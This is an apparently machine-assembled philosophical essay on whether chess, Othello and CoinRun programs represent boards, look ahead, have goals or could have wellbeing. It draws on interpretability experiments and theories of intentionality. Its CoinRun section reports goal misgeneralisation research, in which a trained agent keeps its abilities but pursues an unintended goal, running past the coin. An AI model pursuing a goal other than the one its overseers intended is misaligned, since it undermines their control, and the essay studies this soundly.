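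In the Othello network, the intervention changed the pattern of activity for a black tile on e4 into the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white tile there better than a black one. Chalmers thinks this makes a stronger case that the network really represents the tile. If an intervention only makes a network play worse, it may have damaged something that many different calculations need. Such general damage is a much weaker explanation for new moves that fit the altered board.

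Probes and interventions correspond to two ideas in philosophical theories of content, which Chalmers calls *information* and *use*. A state may represent a tile because it varies with the tile, which probes test, or because it leads to behaviour directed at the tile, which interventions test. Many philosophers now appeal to both ideas, because information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

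### Looking ahead without a search

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, plays strong chess even without search. Using a single pass through its 15 layers for each position, it reached a rating of over 2600 on Lichess. It might rely on a huge collection of rules of thumb, such as favoring moves that look like knight forks, or it might have learned to look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates which it does.

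They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for these, and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and then White's rook gives mate on h4.

Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter at which layer. Jenner and colleagues did this with an intervention called *activation patching*. They made a small change to each puzzle, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activity for one square at one layer from the changed version into the original. If this made the network less likely to find the winning move, the activity it replaced had contained information the network needed.

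The change has to be subtle. In the undefended-knight position, moving Black's pawn from h7 to h6 would work, because it makes the capture a good move without changing the material count. Jenner and colleagues found such changes automatically by looking for those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the altered square mattered most in the early layers, and g6, where the knight was about to go, mattered most in the late ones. More surprisingly, the most important square in the middle layers was h4, where the rook would give mate two half-moves later. Across all the puzzles, patching the destination of the move two half-moves later at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the largest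 effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues also found a possible route for this information. An *attention head* is a part of the network that moves information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often moved it from the later move's square to the immediate move's square. When they set the single number controlling this connection to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 moved information between squares linked by a knight, bishop or rook move, and some of these seemed to help work out what a piece could do from its future square.

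A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

The probe and the interventions together are good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. The evidence doesn't extend to chess positions in general, because Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they say they don't expect it in every position. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection, and the results were weaker in puzzles where it landed elsewhere.

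The squares of the opponent's reply were not similarly important, which is also odd, because looking ahead in chess involves considering what the opponent will do. Jenner and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that the reply may usually be obvious, or that the first move may remain good even if the network doesn't find the best reply.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a tension in Leela between its learned look-ahead and its learned priors, roughly the habits it picked up in training, and argues that the priors can override the look-ahead. If so, the network may have what it needs to find the winning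 move and still play another one.

The same paper cites similar evidence of learned planning in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, from Bush and colleagues in 2025 and Taufeeque and colleagues in 2026. But it also cites a 2025 finding by Nikankin and colleagues that networks can do arithmetic with a mixture of rules of thumb instead of the general method one would expect. We can therefore infer little from good performance alone about which kind of process a network has learned.

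### When is an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets four conditions for language models (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), which also help sort the evidence from games.

Game-playing networks do well on accuracy, since researchers can check any claim about the board. They can also test use by intervention, and have found evidence of it in both the Othello network and Leela. But if Leela's habits sometimes override its look-ahead, the use is only partial, because a state that represents the winning line doesn't guide action when it has no effect on the move.

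Coherence requires more than getting single facts right. If a network represents a white tile on e4, it shouldn't also represent the square as empty. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could make the connection in both directions. A high probe score on individual tiles doesn't rule out gaps of this kind.

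A weaker version of uniformity makes sense within a single game. Cruz found that Leela uses similar internal mechanisms for different future moves, which is some evidence that it doesn't use a separate trick for every case.

Even if a state meets all four conditions, it may not be clear which attitude it is. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the activity on h4 concerns a rook that isn't there yet. The state is closer to a supposition about what would happen after the sacrifice, or perhaps an intention to give mate on h4, than to a false belief that the rook is already there. Chalmers points out that probes work for belief-like states but don't obviously extend to goals or probabilities.

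He proposes a more ambitious aim, *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining a system through its attitudes to propositions. Ideally, a "thought log" would list all the important attitudes as they occur. In his sample log, from a chess game, the system has the goal of winning, has a credence of 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

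A programmer could easily write such a log for the plain program by printing the stored board and the score of each move and translating them into sentences. This is much harder for a network like Leela, because a researcher needs a separate probe for each proposition and has to think of the proposition in advance. The researcher would therefore miss an idea that no chess player has had. Outside games, the researcher also has the problem of knowing the right answers needed to train the probe.

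Chalmers introduces *generalised propositional attitudes* so that this project doesn't have to wait until philosophers agree on whether machines have minds. These include states that work somewhat like beliefs or desires but need not be mental or resemble sentences. A mouse's map of its surroundings can count, and so can a thermostat's representation that the temperature is 60 degrees. The plain program's stored board easily qualifies, and the Othello network's representation of the tiles very probably does too.

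By design, this leaves open whether any of these systems has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Chalmers thinks that several notions are close to belief, and that disputes about which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. This seems right for the thermostat, because everyone agrees how it works. It is less convincing for Leela, because people who agreed on a definition of belief could still disagree about what the network represents, and experiments could show that one of them is wrong.

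The experiments support representationalism most, because the interventions provide evidence that internal states have causal powers and the probes give some idea of their content. The results also fit Millhouse's test for real patterns, since a simple probe is a short program that computes an interpretation from the system itself. The support for psychofunctionalism is more modest, because although human players also look ahead, a few matching steps in a selection of puzzles don't amount to thinking about chess as people do.

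The findings do not affect Davidson's argument, because he thinks belief requires the idea of a mistake, and a network may represent every tile on the board and still lack that idea. Those who define belief by dispositions to act can also ignore the probe results, because their definition does not require any particular state inside the program.

Dennett's account doesn't require one either, but the results are still relevant to it. A spectator who assumes that Leela will play the winning move whenever its look-ahead can find it will sometimes be wrong if its habits favor a different move. To predict Leela's mistakes, the spectator needs to take the design stance and find out which habits training has left in the network.

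## What, if anything, does a game program want?

Researchers can probe a network for a black tile on e4 because they know what to look for and can check the answer. They have no such check for what the network is trying to achieve. Even the plain chess program, which anyone can read line by line, has no entry labelled "goal". People who say it wants something may mean any of four things.

When people say that a game program wants something, they may mean its designer's aim, which was presumably for the program to win games. If the program learned to play, they may mean the reward that training pushed it to increase. They may mean the evaluation function, which the program uses during play to find the move with the best score. Or they may mean whatever goal best predicts its moves, even if nothing in the code corresponds to it.

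### Four candidates and one knight

The undefended knight separates these candidates, because capturing it allows a mate that the weaker plain program, which searches only three half-moves, doesn't find.

| Candidate for the desire | What it amounts to | Does it favour the capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's aim | Winning games | No |
| Reward in training | None for the plain program, which never learned; the result of the game for AlphaZero | No, unless Black is lost anyway |
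| Evaluation function | Material, with mate worse than any loss | Yes with a search of three half-moves, no with four |
| Best predictor of the weaker program's moves | The best material count three half-moves ahead | Yes |

The designer's aim has the weakest claim to being what the program wants. If the programmer starts hoping that the program will lose, it still plays the same moves. If she sets the value of a knight to zero, the program no longer has a reason to prefer capturing one. List's conditions for free will require an agent's beliefs and desires to be "difference-making causes" of its actions. The piece values meet that standard, but the programmer's hopes don't once she has finished writing the program.

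This doesn't quite show that the program wants material. It ranks mate above any amount of material, so a spectator could say that it wants to win and believes extra material will help. But that belief was the programmer's. The program contains no statement connecting material with winning, so it can't stop valuing a rook in positions where the rook is useless, and it won't give up the rook for a mate beyond its search.

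AlphaZero's reward doesn't depend on material, so a win with one pawn left earns the same +1 as a rout. White is a knight ahead and can quite possibly force a win. If so, every black move leads to −1 against perfect play, and a perfect player who cared only about that result would have no preference between the capture and 1...g6, the quiet move that gives the king an escape square. A person who wants to win plays 1...g6 and hopes for a mistake. AlphaZero would very probably avoid the capture too, because its values come from games between imperfect players.

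A program's code may not contain the goal that best predicts its moves, as with the chess program that seemed to want to get its queen out early.

### The coin at the end of the level

In chess the four candidates usually lead to the same moves, so they are hard to tell apart by watching. This is easier in CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well learning programs cope with new levels. The program controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, that kill it on contact. The only reward comes from collecting a coin at the far right.

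In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. It received the screen as pixels and earned 10 points for each coin. Once it played well, they moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The network still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

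Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The network keeps its abilities in the new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish it from plain incompetence using the agent-and-device calculation of Orseau, a co-author. On a small grid, the probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that always headed for the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

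In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their network on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random. The random program often succeeded because the coin often lies on the way. With so many levels the difference is not chance, but it may only mean that the trained network was better at staying alive. In one level the trained network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

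The coin may still have had a slight effect. Langosco and colleagues found that their network missed it less often than they would expect from a network that couldn't detect coins.

Their network had an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* whose estimates of future reward helped train the actor. On 950 images, the estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore also learned to assign high values to the wrong thing, but not to the same thing the actor pursued. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic, the part of this network most like an evaluation function, would have expected the character to stop at the wall.

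### Why training leaves the goal open

Suppose Langosco and colleagues had given the 10 points for reaching the right-hand end of the level instead of for getting the coin. In the training levels, reaching the end and getting the coin always happened together, so every reward would have been the same. With the same random choices, training would have produced a network with exactly the same parameters. The rewards therefore did not favor pursuing the coin over pursuing the end of the level.

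When more than one goal fits the training, which one a network learns depends on how the network and the training procedure work. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, or that can be achieved more often along the way. In another of their games, the network earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

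A network trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level. But varied training only separates goals that someone thought to separate, so a network that reliably finds coins in new places may have the goal of reaching coins, or of reaching anything small and round.

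Training an AlphaZero-like program on ordinary chess doesn't settle whether it wants to win or to give mate, because in training the two were the same thing. Suppose someone changes the rules so that the side that gives mate loses, and adds the new rule to the program without retraining it. The search applies the rules, so it would score any mate it reached as a loss and avoid it. The network would still have the values it learned under the old rules, so it would give high scores to positions in which the program is close to giving mate. As long as the program plays only ordinary chess, this difference between winning and giving mate never affects its moves.

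Recovering the goal after training is difficult. Armstrong and colleagues tested their own product, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, where Armstrong works. The algorithm analysed images from 50 of the new levels without any reward and, by itself, produced two hypotheses, that the original reward had been for the coin or for the right-hand end. A person then had to choose between them, and chose the coin. After further training on that choice, the network collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

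Looking inside networks has not made it simple to identify a program's goals either, as Rajcic and Søgaard found when they examined raw weights. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that where we draw a system's boundary matters for agency, and that choice also matters for goals. In CoinRun, the system's goal depends on whether we take the system to be the actor alone or the actor together with the critic.

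### Agents that learn from results

The network that ran past the coin was pursuing something, though the wrong thing, but a program that sorts photographs doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, tried to explain the difference, starting from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. In Butlin's example, a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system has a state that correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when in that state because of the correlation.

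Butlin objected that an image classifier passes this test. It learns to output "panda" when its internal state goes with pictures of pandas. But its outputs don't affect which picture comes next, and people don't naturally call it an agent. Butlin therefore added the requirement that the system's learning be sensitive to what its outputs lead to.

Learning from reward has this feature. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

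R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose one move earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns nothing but leads to a state where the system can earn 10. Let all estimates start at zero, let γ be 0.9, and let each update correct the whole error. When the system first earns the 10 points, its estimate for that last action rises to 10. The next time it makes the unrewarded move, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for that move becomes 9 and beats the immediate point. From then on the system prefers the move because of what it makes possible, much as a chess player gives up a pawn for an attack.

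Butlin holds that a system is an agent, and has goals, if it produces its outputs as a result of learning that is sensitive in this way. A network that has stopped learning still qualifies, because its past learning explains what it does. A network that has only learned to copy an agent's moves does not qualify, even if it behaves identically to the agent. A planner that uses a model its programmer supplied does not qualify either, because it has learned nothing.

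The plain chess program is a planner of this kind, so on Butlin's account it isn't an agent, but AlphaZero very probably is one. Its training somewhat resembles copying, in that each update pulls its network towards the moves the search favoured, but the search uses the network's own values, and the program's own moves determine how its training games go.

The verdict on the plain program depends on the requirement of learning, which is open to dispute. Dennett asked why evolution or design couldn't set up the same connections. One reply is that thermostats and some plants would then be agents. Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying, but mostly accepts Dretske's requirement. He also accepts that a perfect copy of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. By the same reasoning, a file that contained AlphaZero's parameters by chance would play as well as AlphaZero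 but have no goals. Anyone who shares Dennett's view that wanting shows in behaviour will find this hard to accept.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) also claims that learning systems that use a model of their environment to search forward are capable of a form of agency that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely accept that acting intentionally and acting for reasons are closely connected, although many now doubt that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires.

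Forward search has at least the parts needed to combine something like beliefs with something like desires. R-Max, an algorithm that Butlin described in 2022, learns a table of what each action leads to and a table of how much reward each state brings. It then works through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps and takes the first action of the best sequence. The table of consequences is much like a set of beliefs, and the table of rewards is a bit like a set of desires. If such a system declined the knight, it would be because its model predicted mate, and it would take the knight if someone altered the model so that the black king could escape. A Q-learner might also decline the knight, but only because it had learned a low value for the capture, and that value doesn't include the reason.

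*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post, reports that a standard textbook makes a similar comparison, likening learning with a model to goal-directed behaviour in psychology and learning without one to habit. The CoinRun network learned without a model, and its running to the right looks like a habit.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, another forum post, argues that a system that plans with a model is generally trying to do something, but generally not to maximise its reward signal. It compares the system to an agent with desires plus "a little demon" that manipulates them. The reward changes the agent's desires without necessarily being one of them.

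### Pleasure, needs and a stake in the game

Some philosophers would say that none of this is wanting. The *hedonic theory* of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, holds that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. For example, a chess player who wants to win is pleased to see that she has checkmated her opponent. On this theory, if a chess program can't feel anything, it can't want to win, however well it plays.

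Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely out of duty and take no pleasure in it. They add that we could know that visiting aliens had desires without being sure they were conscious. Functionalists, who define a desire by what it does, can accept both examples. A defender of the hedonic theory can answer that the dutiful person doesn't really want to do what duty requires, and many dutiful people would agree.

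Pleasure may also depend on desire instead of the other way round. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe several theories on which a sensation is pleasant because the person who has it desires it. On these theories, defining desire in terms of pleasure would be circular. In Timothy Schroeder's version, pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied. The plain program doesn't compare its latest score with the one before, but a programmer could add that comparison in a line of code. Few people would believe that this line gave the program pleasure, so either the program had no desires to begin with or pleasure requires more than such a comparison.

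Another view is that wanting requires needs, or at least a stake in the outcome. The philosopher John Haugeland made a related point about caring about the game. An animal that finds no food dies. A chess program that loses can start the next game exactly as it started the last, and if someone switches it off one move before it delivers checkmate, nothing in the program registers this as a loss. AlphaZero is a partial exception, because losing games changes its parameters, but only during training.

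A functionalist can reply that needs and wants can each occur without the other. A plant needs water without wanting it, and people want their team to win or a stranger to be rescued even when nothing they need depends on it. Being easy to switch off shows, at most, that the program lacks a desire to keep running. An anaesthetic would stop a human player just as completely, but it wouldn't show that she had never wanted to win.

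This seems right about needs, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. If someone sweeps the pieces off the board, a person who wants to win may protest, set them up again or demand a rematch. The program's supposed desire affects only its choice among legal moves, which is very little if a desire is defined by what it does.

### Would winning be good for it?

According to desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. If a chess program wants to win, then on the simplest of these theories, winning is good for it and beating it makes it worse off.

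Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make this argument for language agents, whose desires are much richer than a game program's. If such agents have desires, the argument needs only two more premises. The first, which a leading theory of wellbeing holds, is that getting what you want is good for you. The second is that anything that can have this kind of good has wellbeing. To support the theory, they use Fred Feldman's example of a man who wants peace and quiet instead of sensory pleasure, gets what he wants, and dies happy. They conclude that there is a significant probability that some AI systems have wellbeing, and that people should therefore be careful how they treat them.

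Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against a reply many people will make, that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that isn't conscious. They ask us to imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then to suppose it gains one unchanging experience of a plain white visual field. The being is now conscious, but it is hard to believe that the white field has made its satisfied desires start to matter. They also point out that someone's life can improve during a dreamless sleep if something she wants happens. A critic can answer that she is still capable of consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this answer has a serious problem, because it allows a being to have wellbeing without ever having an experience.

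The argument also risks implying that too many things have wellbeing, including companies and characters in novels. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest excluding anything that works like a marionette, whose every movement we explain by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. This would exclude the program that passes its positions to a hidden grandmaster, but not the plain program, because its programmers didn't have this knight in mind when they wrote it. However, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also place self-driving cars considerably further from people than language agents, because the cars represent less and can do less, and a chess program hardly belongs closer to people than a car does.

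Some desire-satisfaction theorists count only certain desires. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to bring it about. In an example from Warren Quinn, a man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, and another radio playing presumably does him no good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it reasoned from its basic goals to that action. The plain chess program does fairly well by that test, because it works out which move leads to the best count. The network jumping against the wall is somewhat like Quinn's man. Butlin's test for agency ranks the network above the chess program.

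Even someone who accepts the argument would struggle to benefit a chess program, because it is unclear what would satisfy it. If it wants material, letting it take a knight would help for only about one move. If it wants a high score, a programmer could add a thousand points to its score for every position, but the program would play exactly as before, and it is hard to believe that it would be better off.

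## Are the program's states about chess at all?

The plain chess program stores a 2 in its entry for d4, and anyone who has read Shannon's design will say that the 2 represents a white knight. But the number doesn't look like a knight, and the program would run exactly the same way if nobody had ever played chess. If its states aren't about chess, it has no beliefs about chess either, however well those states guide its moves. In philosophy, the problem of content is to explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another.

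A state's physical make-up does little to explain what it represents. *Philosophy*, a chapter in a cognitive science textbook, lists several representations of a man called John, including his name, a picture of him and a magnetic record in a computer, and these have nothing physical in common. A more promising explanation is that a state gets its content from its place in a structure. The 2 would then represent a knight because the program lets it move and capture as knights do. But something other than chess may fit the same structure.

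### Chess or a war

In "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), the philosopher Jerry Fodor took up a suggestion by another philosopher, Georges Rey, and imagined two computers. One simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and the other a game of chess, but their internal operations are "identical, step by step" (quoted in Rapaport 2015, *On the Relation of Computing to the World*). According to Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, the paper's target was artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics explains the meaning of a symbol by the procedures a computer carries out with it. If those procedures alone determined meaning, the symbols in Fodor's two machines would mean the same things, although one machine's symbols are supposed to be about pawns and the other's about tanks.

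Such a pair would be easy to build from an ordinary chess engine, because a separate program draws the board. Someone could replace that program with one that shows armoured brigades on a map of 64 districts and calls the king a headquarters. The engine would receive the same text, search the same continuations and send back the same moves.

Rapaport takes a simpler example from Michael Rescorla, in which a machine doubles a row of strokes. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine computes 2n. Some textbooks write n as n + 1 strokes, so that zero gets a stroke too. The machine then produces 2n + 2 strokes, which stand for 2n + 1. If people use the extra stroke only for the input and count the output normally, the answer is 2n + 2. So the same machine computes three different functions, depending on how its users read the strokes.

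Rapaport asks whether the chess and war programs are one algorithm or two. They are one if an algorithm has the form "Do P", and two if it has the form "To achieve goal G, do P". He doesn't commit to an answer, but suggests that the goal comes from how people interpret the inputs and outputs.

McCarthy expected that a machine would almost never have two different good readings, just as a long cryptogram almost never has two solutions. Fodor's example doesn't refute him, because the war in it is unlike real wars. Armies don't take turns, and anyone who used a chess engine to predict the Six Day War would do badly. Any rival reading has to be about something with the structure of chess.

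One such rival is the mirror image. In the position with the undefended knight, neither side can castle, and the other rules of chess treat left and right alike, so everything in the program that fits a white knight on d4 also fits a white knight on e4 in the reflected position. There the black rook stands on e8, and capturing the knight allows the same mate from the other side (1...Rxe4 2.Rh8+ Re8 3.Rxe8 mate). The entry is about d4 only because people call the fourth column "d" and a programmer connected the entry with that label.

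### Derived meaning and the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle would say that the program's states have only *derived* intentionality. An encyclopaedia is about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and use it to inform themselves. Human thoughts have *original* intentionality, which doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation. On this view, a chess computer's stored board is about the position in the same way a printed diagram is, and its goal of winning also derives from its makers.

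Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook and passes back other characters, which readers of Chinese take for sensible answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

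The set-up works for chess too. Suppose a woman who has never heard of the game receives the line of text for the undefended-knight position and a rulebook that spells out the plain program's search. After some months of work with pencil and paper, she hands back `g7g6`. A chess player outside would say that she declined the knight and gave her king an escape square, but she doesn't know that there is a knight or a king.

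Some critics answer that the person in the room is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system can understand what the person doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that he was the whole system, and would still know no Chinese. (Others would put the program in charge of a robot body.)

Rapaport disagrees with Searle for a different reason. Before he taught a class on spreadsheets, his teaching assistant told him to enter numbers in two cells and a formula in a third. He followed her instructions and added the numbers without knowing that he was adding. Rapaport argues that the person in Searle's room could likewise discover that they had been understanding Chinese all along. The argument is less convincing for understanding than for adding, because a person can add without knowing it, but understanding Chinese seems to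 include knowing what some of the words mean.

Dennett attacked the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He considered a vending machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state that means, roughly, "quarter here now", and if a worthless slug produces that state, the machine has made a mistake. Standard vending machines cannot tell Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from American quarters. If someone ships the machine to Panama, and its new owners chose it to accept balboas, the same state now means "balboa here now" and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

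Nearly everyone accepts this about vending machines. Dennett held that it is also true of people, and he used another story to make that plausible. Suppose you want to sleep until 2401, and you build a giant robot to carry and protect your capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make alliances with other robots. Since you are unconscious, it must form its own plans, some of which may turn out badly for you. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's planning is only "as if" planning. But on Richard Dawkins's picture of organisms as survival machines, people stand in much the same relation to their genes as the robot does to you. Human intentionality would then be derived too, from natural selection.

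One objection is that natural selection has no thoughts from which anything could derive its meaning. Dennett agreed that selection represents nothing, but replied that it can still favour a design for one reason and not another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because of their rhythm. He also accepted that where the evidence supports two readings of what a state is for, no deeper fact decides between them, for a person's thoughts as much as for the vending machine. This is uncomfortable because someone who thinks she sees a horse will probably feel that there is such a fact.

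If Dennett is right, having designers doesn't disqualify a chess engine from having beliefs, but his argument doesn't show that it has any. He counted Davidson and Haugeland among those who shared his doubts about original intentionality, and both set conditions for thought that a chess program doesn't meet. His view also makes the connection between chess and the engine with the war display rather fragile because, like the vending machine, the engine would have states about brigades once its new owners had chosen it for that job.

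### Does the meaning explain anything?

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that computers lack something essential, but he gave a more testable account of what they lack. In a 1985 lecture, "Machines and the Mental", he argued that a symbol's meaning must help explain what the system does. Beckermann's German paper *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* quotes the lecture at length and criticises it.

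Dretske's main example is a police dog trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in luggage. Some state in the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is nearby and makes the tail move. In one sense, that state means that marijuana is present. But Dretske denied that the dog believes there is marijuana in the bag, because "it isn't the fact that it means this that explains the tail movement". When the dog's handler smells marijuana and wags a finger, the meaning of her internal state does explain the movement. Dretske thought machines are like the dog in this respect.

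Meanings are abstract, so one may wonder how they could cause anything. Dretske pointed out that a difference in weight is abstract too, yet the difference between a basketball and a bowling ball can tip a balance. He also gave the example of a doorbell, whose ringing means that someone is at the door because the two usually go together. Experiencing this connection changes how a person responds to the bell, so the connection helps to explain what she does.

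Beckermann objects that this would still include dogs. Suppose a dog called Hasso has learned that a bell means there is food in the kitchen. He runs there when it rings, and by the standard applied to the doorbell, the bell's meaning explains why. His owner then decides to ring the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen, and may be surprised to find no food. Beckermann concludes that Hasso acts on the meaning he has learned to associate with the bell. He thinks the same is true of people, who don't react to every sign that means "fire" because they don't know every language.

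The plain chess program doesn't meet even the looser standard of the doorbell. *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (Dretske 1986) requires that symbols have relevance for the entity manipulating them. The 2 in the entry for d4 makes the program consider certain moves, and it would do the same under the war display. The fact that the 2 stands for a knight explains why the programmer wrote instructions that treat it this way. But that explanation depends on the programmer's understanding of chess, and the program has no experience of knights that could have shaped its response.

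AlphaZero is different, because it learned from its own games. Dretske gave his lecture more than thirty years before AlphaZero existed, so the claim that self-play meets his demand is an inference, though a natural one. Suppose that some pattern of activity in the network occurs mostly when a king is trapped on its back row. At the start of training, the pattern has no consistent effect on play. The side with the trapped king tends to lose from these positions, so training lowers the value the network gives them for that side. The pattern then leads the program to avoid such positions because it occurred with trapped kings and defeats in earlier games, not because a programmer gave it that role.

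Dretske himself allowed, in correspondence with Dennett, that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have any when it was created. This would apply only to what AlphaZero's network has learned. It would not cover which input grid stands for white knights, because the designers decided that.

Fodor found a weakness in Dretske's appeal to learning. A state can be mistaken only once it has a settled meaning, so there must be a point at which learning stops, and Fodor questioned whether anything marks that point. This is a serious difficulty when the account is applied to animals. AlphaZero's learning does have a clear end, since its developers stop adjusting the parameters and then let it play matches. But they choose when to stop for practical reasons, such as the training budget, and it would be odd if that choice gave the network's states settled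 meanings they had lacked until then.

Dretske holds that a system that can't get anything wrong doesn't represent anything. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes his later claim that only a system that can misrepresent has something approaching meaning when it gets things right. But it is hard to say when a state is wrong. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say either that its eye misrepresented the pellet as a fly or that it correctly represented a small dark moving thing. Likewise, if the network's pattern occurs when the king has an escape square, it may be wrongly representing a trapped king or correctly representing a king behind three pawns.

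The number v, AlphaZero's estimate of the result, is a better candidate for a state that is about chess. Training corrected it against the actual results of games, so it has a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how we describe it. The weaker plain program has no such standard. When it takes the undefended knight, its count of 8 points to 8 is accurate as a count of material. The count is a mistake only if it is supposed to measure who is winning, which is a purpose the programmer gave it.

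### Holding the pieces to the rules

John Haugeland, whose account starts from the rules of the game, expected more of a player. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes the two sorts of skill his account requires. *Mundane skills* are the abilities needed to play, such as recognising the pieces, moving them and noticing that one's king is in check. *Constitutive skills* are the abilities needed to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules that make the game chess.

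A rook is a rook only under the rules. If a rook jumps over a pawn, a player has to conclude that her opponent has cheated, that she herself has misread the board, or that they are no longer playing chess. If both players accepted whatever happened, nothing would distinguish an illegal rook move from a piece of wood changing place. So Haugeland thought that playing chess requires caring whether the rules are kept, and holding oneself and the pieces to them.

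A chess program follows the rules more strictly than any person because it chooses only among legal moves. It can't cheat, so following the rules doesn't involve resisting a temptation to break them. If it also receives only legal positions, it never has to detect an illegal one.

Stockfish's new check for illegal positions is a constitutive skill of a sort. The engine shuts down when it finds one, which could even be called a refusal to play. But Haugeland asked for "resilient" abilities. A person who sees an impossible position may retrace the moves, suspect that someone has knocked the table, call the arbiter, or conclude that she made the mistake herself.

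Programmers could add most of this. Chess websites already reject illegal moves more reliably than a human arbiter would. Haugeland's objection therefore has to rest on caring. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Haugeland and the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, also stresses that rules have a social dimension. People who use a chess website expect one another to follow the rules and would complain if the site began to let rooks jump over other pieces, whereas its program would allow the moves.

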